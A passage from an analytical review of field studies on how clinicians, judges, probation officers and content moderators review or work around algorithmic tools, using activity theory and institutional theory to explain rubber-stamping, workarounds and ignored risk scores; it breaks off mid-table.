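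The same radiologists were less sure of themselves when the tool flagged nothing. One said that she sometimes wanted an extra image because of a small asymmetry, but if the AI hadn't flagged it, she now told herself, "I can skip it without any problems." Another found it reassuring when the tool didn't flag an opacity that she could see. Radiologists regarded these slight doubts as subjective and the software as more objective. One had also told a patient that the AI had found no high probability of cancer.

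The French interviews could help explain the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers with AI missed more of the cancers that the tool had left unmarked, although they paused to look almost as often. The interviews suggest that a radiologist can see a faint sign, feel uneasy about it, and drop it because the AI has not marked it.

Radiologists seem to overrule AI more easily when they can name a fact it lacks, such as earlier surgery in that breast, than when something about the result merely bothers them. This fits Urbanside, where the chest radiologists could examine the scan to turn a vague disagreement into a specific one. It might also explain why Urbanside's breast radiologists wouldn't forgo a biopsy just because the tool had flagged nothing, since they were describing areas that already looked suspicious. But the evidence that radiologists are reassured when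 a tool flags nothing comes from only a few interviews.

Some trainees worried that the AI would influence them before they had learned to judge for themselves. The X-ray and the AI report opened on the screen together, and the trainees couldn't help seeing the report's red or green label. Some looked away, closed the report and kept it closed until they had read the X-ray. This informally restored the order that Urbanside's procedures required. In Leont'ev's terms, they were trying to learn each step of reading an X-ray deliberately, so that they would have a conscious procedure to fall back on later.

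### Signing a text that someone else has drafted

An article in the AI Incident Database reports that American health systems also use AI to listen to patients' visits and write clinical notes. A doctor who signs such a note has to check prose, which is a different task from checking a mark on a scan.

Anichini and colleagues observed that radiologists writing their own reports left things out on purpose. One didn't mention a harmless calcification in a 75-year-old because it would change nothing. Another omitted tiny nodules that didn't worry him, because the doctor who received the report might order needless tests. A radiologist would describe harmless cysts in the liver if the patient also had a metastasis there, but wouldn't necessarily mention cysts in the kidneys. Radiologists also sometimes recorded that they hadn't been able to see part of the body, to suggest a further examination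 or protect themselves against a lawsuit.

A draft could therefore be correct in every sentence and still be a bad report. The person signing it would have to ask what the next doctor will do after reading it, what is missing, and what shouldn't be there, and comparing each statement with the image wouldn't answer that. One of the radiologists thought colleagues notice the difference. He said that if he sent them stereotyped, copied text, they would conclude that he had "plugged it into the machine".

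Here too, review depends on the evidence available for checking. A radiologist can reopen the scan, but a doctor checking a drafted note of a conversation has her memory of it and perhaps a recording that takes as long to play as the visit took. If she signs her notes at the end of a day with 20 patients, she may, like the bone-age radiologists, have little to consult except the text.

### The nurses who made sepsis alerts usable

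*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that calculates every adult emergency patient's risk of sepsis once an hour. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill a patient within days if doctors don't treat it in time. Radiologists decide for themselves what to do with an AI result, but the people who read Sepsis Watch's alerts had no authority to act on them.

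An earlier warning system had failed. It had produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the messages. The designers of Sepsis Watch therefore had a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the alerts on an iPad, instead of sending them to the emergency doctors. She had instructions to phone the doctor about every patient the system classed as septic or at high risk. She was not allowed to diagnose sepsis herself, and the doctor decided whether to treat the patient for it.

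At the threshold the team chose for "high risk", only 20% of the alerts were right. A nurse who only followed her instructions would have made four unnecessary calls for every useful one. But the nurses added a step that the designers hadn't planned. Before phoning, they read through the patient's record so that they could present the whole case and answer the doctor's questions. One called this "due diligence". Sendak and colleagues report that the nurses became experts at assessing sepsis from a distance, although nurses traditionally assess patients in person.

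The nurses also had to manage the doctors, some of whom met the warnings with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm". Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did repair work. The system had disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses repaired them by thinking carefully about how to tell a higher-status colleague about a risk score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they also used their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins consider such work often hidden and undervalued.

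Activity theory describes this case well. Duke changed the division of labour, whereas a hospital that blamed the 86% on individual inattention might have trained doctors to take pop-ups more seriously. The change relieved the doctors and gave the nurses new work, some of which wasn't in any job description. If managers had later set staffing levels by the official procedure, which was to look at the iPad and make a call, they would have left no time for reading the records. The nurses' position also resembles that of the bank employees Lee and colleagues interviewed, who had to explain loan decisions they hadn't made and couldn't change.

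The nurses' extra step shows that people who work around a procedure don't always do less than it requires. The second prediction, that checking becomes automatic, applies only after a long uneventful run. Sendak and colleagues found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time. Four in five alarms were false, and a doctor on the phone told the nurses so, which constantly reminded them that the system could be wrong, but a more accurate system would give fewer of these reminders.

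Both accounts of Sepsis Watch have limits as evidence. Sendak and colleagues developed the system they described. Elish, an anthropologist with independent funding, co-authored both studies, so the studies don't independently confirm each other. The fieldwork behind the paper consisted of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. When the paper came out, a clinical trial was still evaluating whether patients benefited.

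An alert can also lead straight to an order for treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The nurse in charge of the shift told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. The instruction to start treatment followed directly from the alert, whereas at Duke a nurse first read the patient's record and a doctor then decided on treatment.

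### Workarounds to barcode checks

The clearest evidence that conflicting demands cause workarounds comes from an older study that doesn't involve AI. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied nurses who had to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it. The system then checked that the patient, drug, dose, route and time were correct. The roles are reversed in AI review, where a person checks the machine, but in both cases the organisation relies on a step that staff must complete for every patient and that takes time from their other work.

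Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround in hospitals' barcode medication systems, and 31 causes. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* gives the examples of nurses sticking copies of patients' barcodes to their computer carts, or scanning several patients' drugs in advance and carrying them round together. The data covered nearly 308,000 doses at five hospitals. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of drugs, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*. If the 10.3% rate applies to all the doses, nurses made almost 32,000 overrides.

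Even that figure leaves out some of the most serious workarounds. The system records when a nurse overrides an alert, but if she scans a copy of the wristband on her cart, it records that she identified the patient at the bedside. The log shows no problem, although the protection against giving a drug to the wrong person is gone. Similarly, when a reviewer clicks "accept" without reading an AI output, the record shows a review that didn't happen.

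Only some of the 31 causes are contradictions in activity theory's sense. Others were faults that a better printer or a new label could fix, such as drugs with no barcode or labels that covered the code. The contradictions were conflicts between two things that a good nurse should do. If a patient on an intravenous drug is asleep, the nurse has to wake him to scan his wristband or skip the scan and let him rest, and being more careful won't let her do both. A nurse with many patients can either fetch and scan each patient's drugs separately or bring everyone's drugs on time.

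The study supports the third prediction, that workarounds cluster where two demands can't both be met. It links particular shortcuts to particular obstacles that staff met in several hospitals. Individual carelessness would not easily explain that pattern, but the economic explanation does, since every obstacle makes a scan take more time or effort. A stricter test would compare the same nurses on quiet and busy shifts, or before and after the hospital moved the wristband scanner to a place where it didn't wake anyone.

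The case that activity theory adds something is stronger for a later study, because it covers how nurses felt about breaking the rules. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) studied electronic medication systems on six wards of two Australian hospitals. For each hospital, they first mapped the steps that policy required. They then observed 91 shifts or parts of shifts, shadowing nurses in 61 of them, and noted where practice departed from the map. They also held 46 interviews and seven focus groups.

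Most of the nurses felt torn because they thought workarounds were necessary for good care but didn't want to break the rules. Some saw workarounds as a mark of expertise, and some saw them as a danger to patients and themselves. The nurses' inner conflict is close to what Engeström and Sannino call a critical conflict, a painful clash of motives that they treat as a sign of an underlying contradiction. The simple economic formula predicts when a nurse will skip a scan, but it doesn't predict that she will feel guilty about skipping one that isn't worth the time it takes.

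Debono and colleagues also note that workarounds almost never appear in official documents and that staff rarely discuss them openly, which fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of procedures kept for show. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds, although the researchers routinely saw them on the wards. The hospitals had used their systems for about six years, so these difficulties did not arise because the technology was new. A manager who relied on the policy, the log and the nurses' accounts could have concluded that everyone was following the procedure.

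## Field studies of courts and probation offices

Engeström, Katherine Brown, Carol Christopher and Judith Gregory followed a civil trial in southern California for a 1991 study in the newsletter of the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition. The owners of a 240-unit condominium complex wanted about six million dollars from the developer to repair construction defects. The court used no AI, but the study shows how activity theorists analyse legal work.

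At first the researchers found hardly any disturbances to analyse, because the lawyers were so polite and well rehearsed during the two weeks in which 43 witnesses testified. Then they realised that the judge had the court reporter transcribe the "sidebars", short private conferences in which a judge settles a procedural dispute out of the jury's hearing. The trial had 19 of them. In 12, the judge simply ruled and the trial continued as before. In six, the judge and the lawyers solved a problem together. For example, a nervous witness was about to repeat what a fire investigator had told her, which the hearsay rule forbids. The defence lawyer said he wouldn't object if his opponent asked her leading questions, although the rules normally forbid those too. In the remaining sidebar, the judge lectured the lawyers on cooperation, and neither visibly responded.

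The researchers connect such disturbances to a complicated division of labour, increasingly complex cases, and caseloads growing much faster than the number of judges. The county had responded with a "fast track" programme that assigned each complex case to a single judge instead of passing it between specialised departments. This judge had added an "issues conference" of his own just before the trial, to get the two sides to work together. In interviews afterwards, both sides' lawyers confused it with a conference that the fast track already required. The plaintiffs' lawyer complained that it had come too late, and said the lawyers could have avoided several sidebars by discussing those points there.

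His remark is the study's best evidence that the organisation of the work caused disturbances. The evidence for a link to caseload is weaker, because Engeström and his co-authors relied on other scholars' research to show that caseloads were rising and didn't compare busy courts with quiet ones. Lawyers would argue about what an expert may testify to even in an unhurried court. Engeström (2008), in *Teamwork between Adversaries*, again points to caseloads and the division of labour.

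The lawyers' misunderstanding is more relevant to human review than the sidebars are. Despite their experience, they sat through a two-hour conference without realising what the judge meant it to do. Similarly, many judges in Pennsylvania didn't know what a new risk assessment instrument was for, and some didn't know it existed.

### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment instrument. The tool, which courts began using in July 2020, adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, places the defendant in a low, typical or high risk category. But the judge sees neither the total nor the category. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information"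 appear in a small box on the sentencing form, as a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background. The commission hoped that these pre-sentence reports would help judges identify people suited to alternatives to prison.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people (though the roles she lists add up to 22), including 15 judges from five counties, probation officers and commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Others called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". One judge did not believe the county had such a tool and called a supervisor during the interview.

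Pruss approached 86 judges, and only 17% took part. The likely bias in who took part makes the main finding more convincing, because judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree to an interview, and some declined because they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The low response rate is a bigger problem for Pruss's explanation, because the other 71 judges may have had different reasons for ignoring the tool.

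She attributes this to a combination of three organisational causes. One is that counties had different norms about pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered them in every case that went to trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. None of the 15 judges wanted to change, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant.

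Another cause is that the commission removed information from the tool. Between 2017 and 2019 it received over 100 public statements, most of them hostile, and many critics warned that the tool would perpetuate racial bias. An earlier version had displayed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission took out the most controversial features one by one, until judges saw only the box. Activists regarded the weakened tool as a win, but over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

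The last cause is poor communication. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. All but two of the judges misunderstood something about the tool, and several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. She thinks the pandemic doesn't fully explain the problem. One judge had an online training session running in the background while she interviewed them.

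Researchers often attribute "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow algorithms, to a lack of confidence in them. Pruss argues that distrust can't adequately explain why Pennsylvania judges generally didn't use a risk assessment tool. A narrow majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data. They mostly raised doubts about the tool's predictions late in the interview, after she asked about their concerns. Four judges were committed advocates of risk assessment, yet only one of them regularly consulted the tool. A self-described "cheerleader" preferred a more detailed tool that the county's probation officers already included in their reports. Pruss also doubts that judges ignored the tool because they feared losing skills or being monitored, since nobody was using it to monitor them and most of them accepted sentencing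 guidelines, which also limit their discretion.

The four advocates are her best evidence. The timing of the other judges' doubts is weaker evidence, because someone who has never noticed a tool has no reason to distrust it until an interviewer brings it up. About half of the judges did object that the tool overlooked the defendant's humanity. If the training had reached them, distrust might have become the main obstacle.

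Following the tool could also have harmed the people it was supposed to help. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to let anyone "sit 8 more weeks in jail" because of a computer program. A probation officer had feared a surge in requests for reports, with no extra staff to write them, and was relieved when judges didn't use the tool and the surge never came.

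### Judges who use the score when it helps them

In some other courts, judges see an actual score and make more use of it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and spent 50 hours watching pretrial hearings in one of them. In these hearings, which typically last about five minutes, a judge decides whether someone who has just been arrested will wait for trial in jail, at home, or at home under conditions such as a curfew.

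The judges cited the score when it helped them manage competing pressures, and otherwise set it aside. One pressure was time. Judge Brown said he tried to find out what lay behind a high score, but he found scores most useful when he had just run into court without having read the file, which was also when he was least able to check them.

The judges also had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they could. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. In another case, she interrupted a public defender citing his client's low score and ordered the client detained, because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Like the French radiologists who overruled a mammography tool when they knew about earlier surgery, she could name a factor that the score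 omitted or weighted too heavily.

The third pressure was political. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it the next day. If she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can find out, which also makes it very hard to measure a catch rate for pretrial decisions.

A score gives judges some protection from criticism. Judge Hall said he sometimes used it to justify a decision that a victim opposed, such as not locking someone up. Many judges began their hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, they gave their own view of the case "despite" the score. Judges can therefore shift some of the blame for their decisions onto the score, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, where a human takes the blame for the technology.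 Esthappan concludes that judges mainly use scores to legitimise harsh decisions, but Judge Hall's example is one of leniency, and the study didn't measure how the scores affected outcomes.

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. Some judges apparently follow recommendations based on scores they doubt, and those decisions would count as agreement in an agreement rate.

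The sociologist Angèle Christin found more resistance in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), which compared legal professionals with web journalists. Both groups limited the influence of algorithms on their daily work through foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. According to Esthappan's summary of her research, judges in one southern court saw the scores as a way to oversee their work and effectively ignored them. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors" (Stanford News, 2017). Christin calls the gap between the algorithms' intended and actual effects "decoupling", a term from Meyer and Rowan.

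Gaming a tool can mean changing its inputs until the result matches one's own opinion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Christin and her colleague Sarah Brayne found that where professionals did adopt algorithmic tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. In pretrial work, one such part is the office that prepares the score.

### Changing the answers

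For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, fill in the risk factors, and send the court a report with the tool's recommendation. The officers therefore help produce the output they review.

Some of the risk factors are open to interpretation. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, whether or not they paid tax on their earnings. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Officers also changed answers on purpose. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether different answers about employment or drug use changed the recommendation. The recommendation usually stayed the same, but when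 it changed, the officer sometimes kept the new result.

Officers can also formally override the recommendation by giving a written reason, but state guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of cases. They can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding a note about the defendant's circumstances.

| What the officer does | Counts towards the 15% limit? | What the judge sees | How an agreement rate would count it |
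|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the recommendation | Yes | The officer's own recommendation, with reasons | Disagreement |
| Adds a note about the circumstances | No | The tool's recommendation, with reasons to depart from it | Agreement |
| Changes an answer about employment or drug use | No | A recommendation that already suits the officer | Agreement |

Suppose an officer disagrees with 25 of 100 recommendations. She overrides 15 and deals with the other ten through notes and changed answers. The log will show 85% agreement, although she agreed with only 75%, and her supervisor will see that she has kept to the override limit.

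This supports the prediction that workarounds cluster where two demands conflict, since officers have to use their professional judgment but may not disagree with the tool too often. Riley also found workarounds in places with no formal override. In one, supervisors added their own written accounts to the papers that judges read. Activity theory would expect workarounds in these places too, because officers had no authorised way to disagree. But the theory doesn't explain why officers under the same state rules behaved so differently. One believed that nobody should override the tool, while an officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction overrode it so often that the state questioned him. Lipsky's account of officials with their own ideas about the job explains this better.

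Blame also affected the officers' decisions. Some felt that prosecutors held them personally responsible when the tool recommended releasing someone accused of domestic violence or a sexual offence against a child. One agency added a disclaimer to every report stating that the computer had generated the recommendation and that it didn't reflect the staff's opinions. One officer opposed bail in rape cases even when the tool recommended release, so that a judge who disagreed would have to overrule the officer. This partly fits the prediction that responsibility stays with the reviewer after authority has moved elsewhere. But the officers still had authority to override the tool, and an economist would also expect them to avoid blame in these ways.

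### Assessments that probation officers complete and don't use

Probation officers, who supervise convicted people in the community, use tools that assess both the risk of reoffending and needs such as addiction treatment. A 2015 study by Viglione, Rudes and Taxman found that officers regularly completed these assessments but didn't directly use the results to decide how to supervise people, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Danielle Rudes*. Many officers used only one of the tool's three versions, and they administered it in different ways. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that officers complete the required assessments but rarely act on the scores. *The Risk-Need-Responsivity Model* (Viglione, 2019) drew on 1,084 hours of ethnographic data and again found that supervision didn't follow the approach the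 assessments were meant to support.

Offices differ in how they use risk assessment tools. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* describes an earlier review of 14 studies of these tools. In two of the studies, more than 70% of the professionals used the tool to manage risk, while in four others fewer than half did. In one study, 80% used it to guide referrals to services, but only 42% used it for another task. General distrust of the tool wouldn't easily explain that difference.

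*Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* suggests that heavy workloads may keep officers from completing assessments as designed. Heavy workloads could explain a careless assessment, but not why an officer would spend time on a careful one and then ignore it. An economist would look at what her supervisor checks. If he can see whether she completed the form but not whether she used it, she protects herself by completing it but gets no extra credit for using it.

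### Lawyers who make the score matter

In New Jersey, lawyers argue in court about a defendant's score on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial instrument. The state replaced a system based on cash bail with one that uses this instrument. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed hearings, interviewed prosecutors and defence lawyers, and analysed more than 560 cases. State law requires the judge to consider the score, a separate framework and both sides' arguments. The framework turns the score into a recommendation, but for certain crimes it must recommend "No Release" however low the score.

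Lawyers challenge the tool's substance, for example by arguing that a variable is misleading or that the score is inaccurate for a particular defendant. They also make procedural arguments about whether the court is using the tool properly. The same lawyer may attack the tool in one case and rely on it in the next. *Dismantling the Master's Algorithm* (Robson, 2024) describes defence lawyers who oppose the system but use the tool to benefit their clients. When the score and the framework disagreed, judges tended to respond predictably, but less so when the lawyers didn't make such arguments.

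New Jersey and Pennsylvania both required a risk assessment instrument by law, but the instrument mattered much more in New Jersey. This fits activity theory's first prediction, since the two states had different rules and divided the labour differently. But the tools also differed. New Jersey's judges got a score and a recommendation about release, while Pennsylvania's got two words on a form.

New Jersey's courts also come closest to organising the work around finding errors. Defence lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in high scores and prosecutors in low ones, so the judge doesn't have to find every error alone. However, Robson studied what influenced judges, not whether they were right, and a persuasive lawyer can also talk a judge out of following a correct score. The arrangement also depends on defendants having lawyers. In three of the four courts Esthappan studied, judges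 said a shortage of public defenders frequently left defendants without a lawyer.

### A conflict in the work, or a procedure for show?

Activity theory and Meyer and Rowan's theory can both explain why officials complete an assessment and then ignore it. An activity theorist would say that officials complete the form because a rule requires it, but the object of their work is a particular defendant or person on probation, whose case requires something else. Meyer and Rowan would say that the form exists to satisfy outsiders.

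The evidence for a conflict is strongest where researchers can name both demands. Pennsylvania's judges could either follow the tool's suggestion or spare a low-risk defendant two months in jail. Virginia's officers had to use their judgment while staying within the 15% limit. Both conflicts would remain if someone else took over the job.

Pennsylvania also provides the best evidence for a procedure kept for show. Commission staff told Pruss that the law obliged them to introduce the tool, although the public had never supported it. The commission's first analysis, in 2021, found that the tool had made no difference to sentencing, but Pruss's 2023 paper describes it as still in place, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts. The judges' reactions also fit the theory, since many were bored by the tool or unaware of it, whereas the Australian nurses felt torn about their workarounds.

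An activity theorist could reply that the conflict was inside the commission, which had to satisfy both a legislature that demanded a tool and a public that didn't want one. A nearly empty box on a form satisfied the legislature and partly satisfied the public. This is plausible, but it adds little to Meyer and Rowan's account. Activity theory is more useful for explaining why some Pennsylvania judges ignored the commission's instrument but welcomed the other one, which came with reports they already received.

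The studies can't show whether probation officers ignore the scores because they lack time or because the procedure is kept for show. A department could test this by cutting caseloads in one office. If officers there began to use the scores, lack of time would probably have been the obstacle. If they still completed the forms and ignored the scores, the procedure would look more like one kept for show.

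In most of these cases, people made the decisions themselves and the algorithm was kept for appearance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that risk assessment instruments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Rules on human oversight mainly guard against the opposite problem, in which the software makes the decision and a person just signs off on it.

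### From risk scores to generative AI

Most of the instruments in these studies are simple statistical scores. Pennsylvania's adds up points, and the four courts in Esthappan's study used regression, a standard way to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome. Unlike generative AI, none of the instruments produces text.

The findings about organisation should still apply to chatbots. Judges can't review an output if they don't know where to find it, whatever system produced it. A limit on overrides would also encourage staff to hide their disagreement with a chatbot. Staff could change the inputs even more easily, because they can reword a request until they get an answer that suits them and then accept it, which the log will record as agreement.

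Judges and court staff will probably ignore generative AI less often than they ignored the tools in these studies. A judge who ignores a risk score loses little time, because she has to make the decision anyway. If she ignores a draft ruling, she or her clerk has to write one. An overworked court therefore has a stronger reason to accept the draft, which makes rubber-stamping a greater danger.

A draft is also harder to check than a score. It can contain many separate errors, including citations of cases that don't exist, and the judge may adopt its reasoning as their own. New Jersey's lawyers can challenge a risk score because the law requires that they receive it, but they can't challenge an AI draft if the court doesn't tell them it used one.

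## Field studies of content moderation

A content moderator, who decides whether a post can stay on a website, may take a few seconds per post, while a judge in a pretrial hearing has about five minutes for each defendant. For her dissertation, *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) interviewed three moderators at MegaTech, her pseudonym for a large Silicon Valley company that runs a video platform.

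The moderators' work began when a user clicked the flag under a video. Software first checked flagged videos for problems such as pornography or copyright breaches, and cleared or removed those it could. The rest went into a queue. A moderator took ten videos at a time, each displayed as a page of about 30 still images, so he seldom had to play the video itself. He compared the stills with a set of internal rules and entered his decision with a keyboard shortcut, and the next video appeared. After the tenth, he submitted the batch and received another. Moderation companies often then have an auditor re-examine a sample of decisions and score the moderator's accuracy.

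MegaTech's moderators mostly reviewed content that the filters had not resolved, so the interviews are better evidence about fast, repetitive review than about deference to an AI system's answer.

### Deciding in seconds

Max Breen (all names are pseudonyms) reviewed between 1,500 and 2,000 videos a day. By the end of his contract, he thought he spent one to three seconds on each. Even at three seconds each, 2,000 videos take only 100 minutes to view, so he wasn't as short of time as the reviewer with 160 cases. Max kept Twitter or a video of his own open beside the queue. His team's main target was to look at every flagged video within an hour of the flag, and he summed up the priorities as "You want right decisions but you've got a ton of videos to get through".

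Max compared the keyboard shortcuts to touch typing, and Roberts writes that the guidelines became "rote" once moderators had learned them and used them repeatedly. This is close to what Leont'ev meant by an operation. But a moderator's fingers can work automatically while he still thinks about the video, and an experienced moderator may recognise pornography correctly at a glance. Roberts didn't measure how many borderline videos the team got wrong, so we can't tell from her interviews whether the checking itself had become automatic.

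Moderators also have a reason to look quickly that radiologists don't, because looking can harm them. They see executions, abuse and war footage, and a closer look may disturb their sleep as well as take more time. Max said "thank God" when he explained that the still images spared him from watching most of the videos. His colleague Josh Santos said the job took "a certain level of apathy".

An economist can add that distress to the cost of a check. In activity theory, it would be a contradiction, because judging a post requires the close attention that moderators have to avoid to stay well. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes a similar conflict among moderators at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients review their healthcare. They had to keep enough distance to cope with upsetting stories while staying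 engaged enough to protect vulnerable users.

### Who is able to talk

Roberts interviewed seven people in all, from three companies, between June 2012 and January 2013. Three were at MegaTech, two worked for a small Canadian moderation firm, and two had worked on reader comments at an American news site. Several broke nondisclosure agreements by talking to her. She had first tried to recruit moderators at a call centre in Iowa, using flyers and the help of local librarians, but nobody volunteered. When a reporter from the American broadcaster NPR later asked major technology companies for interviews with their in-house moderators, every company refused.

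These restrictions affect what researchers hear. People who have left a company risk less by talking, so former employees are over-represented in accounts of moderation. They may be angrier than those who stayed, or remember an older version of the system. Max, for example, had been out of the job for almost a year. At the Canadian firm, by contrast, Roberts chose a moderator to interview from an executive's list, and he had little reason to include his harshest critics. Roberts also acknowledges that she mainly reached English-speaking workers in the West. For the book, she extended the interviews from Silicon Valley to the Philippines, and she told UCLA, her university, that many contributors had risked quite a bit by taking part.

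### How an accuracy score can reward agreement

An employer who worries about hasty decisions might score moderators on accuracy as well as speed, which requires someone to decide what the right answer was. If a decision counts as correct when it matches the auditor's, a moderator who rejects an AI output gets credit only if the auditor rejects it too.

Comparing two reviewers shows how large this effect might be. One is the careful reviewer from the first example, who stopped 36 of the 40 errors in 1,000 outputs and rejected ten good ones. The other is a moderator who copies the AI every time. The comparison assumes that the auditor never rejects a good output and notices AI errors independently of the careful reviewer.

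| | Score if the auditor notices every AI error | Score if the auditor notices half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Moderator who copies the AI | 96.0% | 98.0% |

With a perfect auditor, the careful reviewer scores higher than the copier. But if the auditor misses half of the AI's errors, 18 of the careful reviewer's 36 valid corrections count against her, and the copier scores higher. She stays ahead only if the auditor catches more than about 64% of the AI's errors. An auditor who works as fast as she does, or who sees the AI's answer first, might not catch that many. If the company sets its target at 95%, the copier passes even with a perfect auditor.

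A low score matters more to someone whose job is insecure. MegaTech hired its moderators through another firm for one year. They could return for a second year after a three-month break, and then had to leave the team for good. The job did not provide health insurance. Josh said many colleagues took on extra projects hoping for a permanent post, but he had seen very able people do this and still lose their jobs. A moderator in that position who often disagreed with the expected answer would be taking a personal risk.

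There is little field evidence on how scoring affects moderators' decisions. Roberts describes jobs with quotas and productivity metrics, and the one-hour target shows how much MegaTech cared about speed, but neither shows that a moderator changed a decision to match an auditor's. The closest first-hand account concerns the rulebook. In a *New Yorker* interview that Le Crosnier reposted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*, Roberts told of a moderator who unsuccessfully disputed a rule on blackface with his supervisor and still had to apply it. To find out whether scoring makes moderators defer to AI, a researcher would need a company's audit records, including cases where the moderator and the auditor disagreed about an AI output.

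### When the software makes people work like software

The Finnish researchers Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen studied moderators who worked alongside AI tools. *Unohda median murros* ("Forget the media disruption"; Ruckenstein, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) describes their project, which combined interviews with a workshop in April 2018. All 13 attendees had moderated content or worked closely with moderation at media companies or moderation firms in the Helsinki area. The researchers also followed the use of one AI tool at the publisher Aller Media and another at the public broadcaster Yle.

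In *Re-humanizing the platform*, their journal article on content moderators, Ruckenstein and Turunen conclude that a machine that works well frees people to do other things, while one that works badly makes people resemble algorithms. The second outcome could occur if a filter sends moderators a stream of doubtful messages and they have time only to sort each one into "allowed" or "forbidden". Ruckenstein and Turunen contrast this sorting with a "logic of care", which means looking after a discussion as a whole as well as removing what breaks the rules. A moderator who works this way might notice that a polite thread is turning nasty before anyone has written a forbidden word.

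Activity theory describes the finding well because sorting messages and caring for a discussion have different objects. Ruckenstein and colleagues also find that moderators are under pressure from both the platform's business model and the wider public discussion, which Engeström would recognise as a contradiction. But the Finnish researchers reached both conclusions without his model, and the project's final report does not include the number of interviews or any measure of errors.

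Yle stopped using its tool in early 2020, saying that only the human eye could make out the tone of a discussion. The broadcaster may have wanted to protect the moderators' craft. Or, more simply, the tool may not have been good enough, in which case human factors research explains the decision without activity theory.

### Volunteers and Reddit's Automoderator

Volunteers do much of the moderating on Reddit. Each of the site's communities, called subreddits, has moderators who enforce its rules. They rely heavily on Automoderator, or "Automod", a program that looks for patterns such as particular words and flags or removes the posts that contain them. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. Frantz (2020), a student who summarized the paper, says the interviewees came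 from five large, active subreddits. Researchers can get much closer to this work than Roberts could to MegaTech's, because they can become moderators themselves. The lead researcher, Shagun Jhaver, had moderated several subreddits for four years.

Automod saves the volunteers time and spares them some disturbing posts, but they have to correct its mistakes, as MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) explains. A program that matches words can't tell an insult from a quotation of one. It therefore deletes some posts that break no rule, and the people who wrote them have to ask a human to look again, according to Input's *AutoMod could help human moderators clean up sites like Reddit*. The volunteers wouldn't have to make these corrections without the tool, but they might have far more work in total.

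In these cases, a human checks the software's action only afterward, and only if someone complains. A person whose first post vanishes may leave instead of complaining. Volunteers also find mistakes in other ways. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of the queue where flagged posts wait for a moderator, explains that both user reports and Automod fill the queue, and that moderators also notice problems while browsing their community like any other member. Moderators can find harmful posts that Automod missed through reports and browsing, but they learn about good posts it removed through complaints.

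MegaTech's contractors and Reddit's volunteers make a useful comparison, because both work through queues that users and software fill.

| | MegaTech's contractors | Reddit's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
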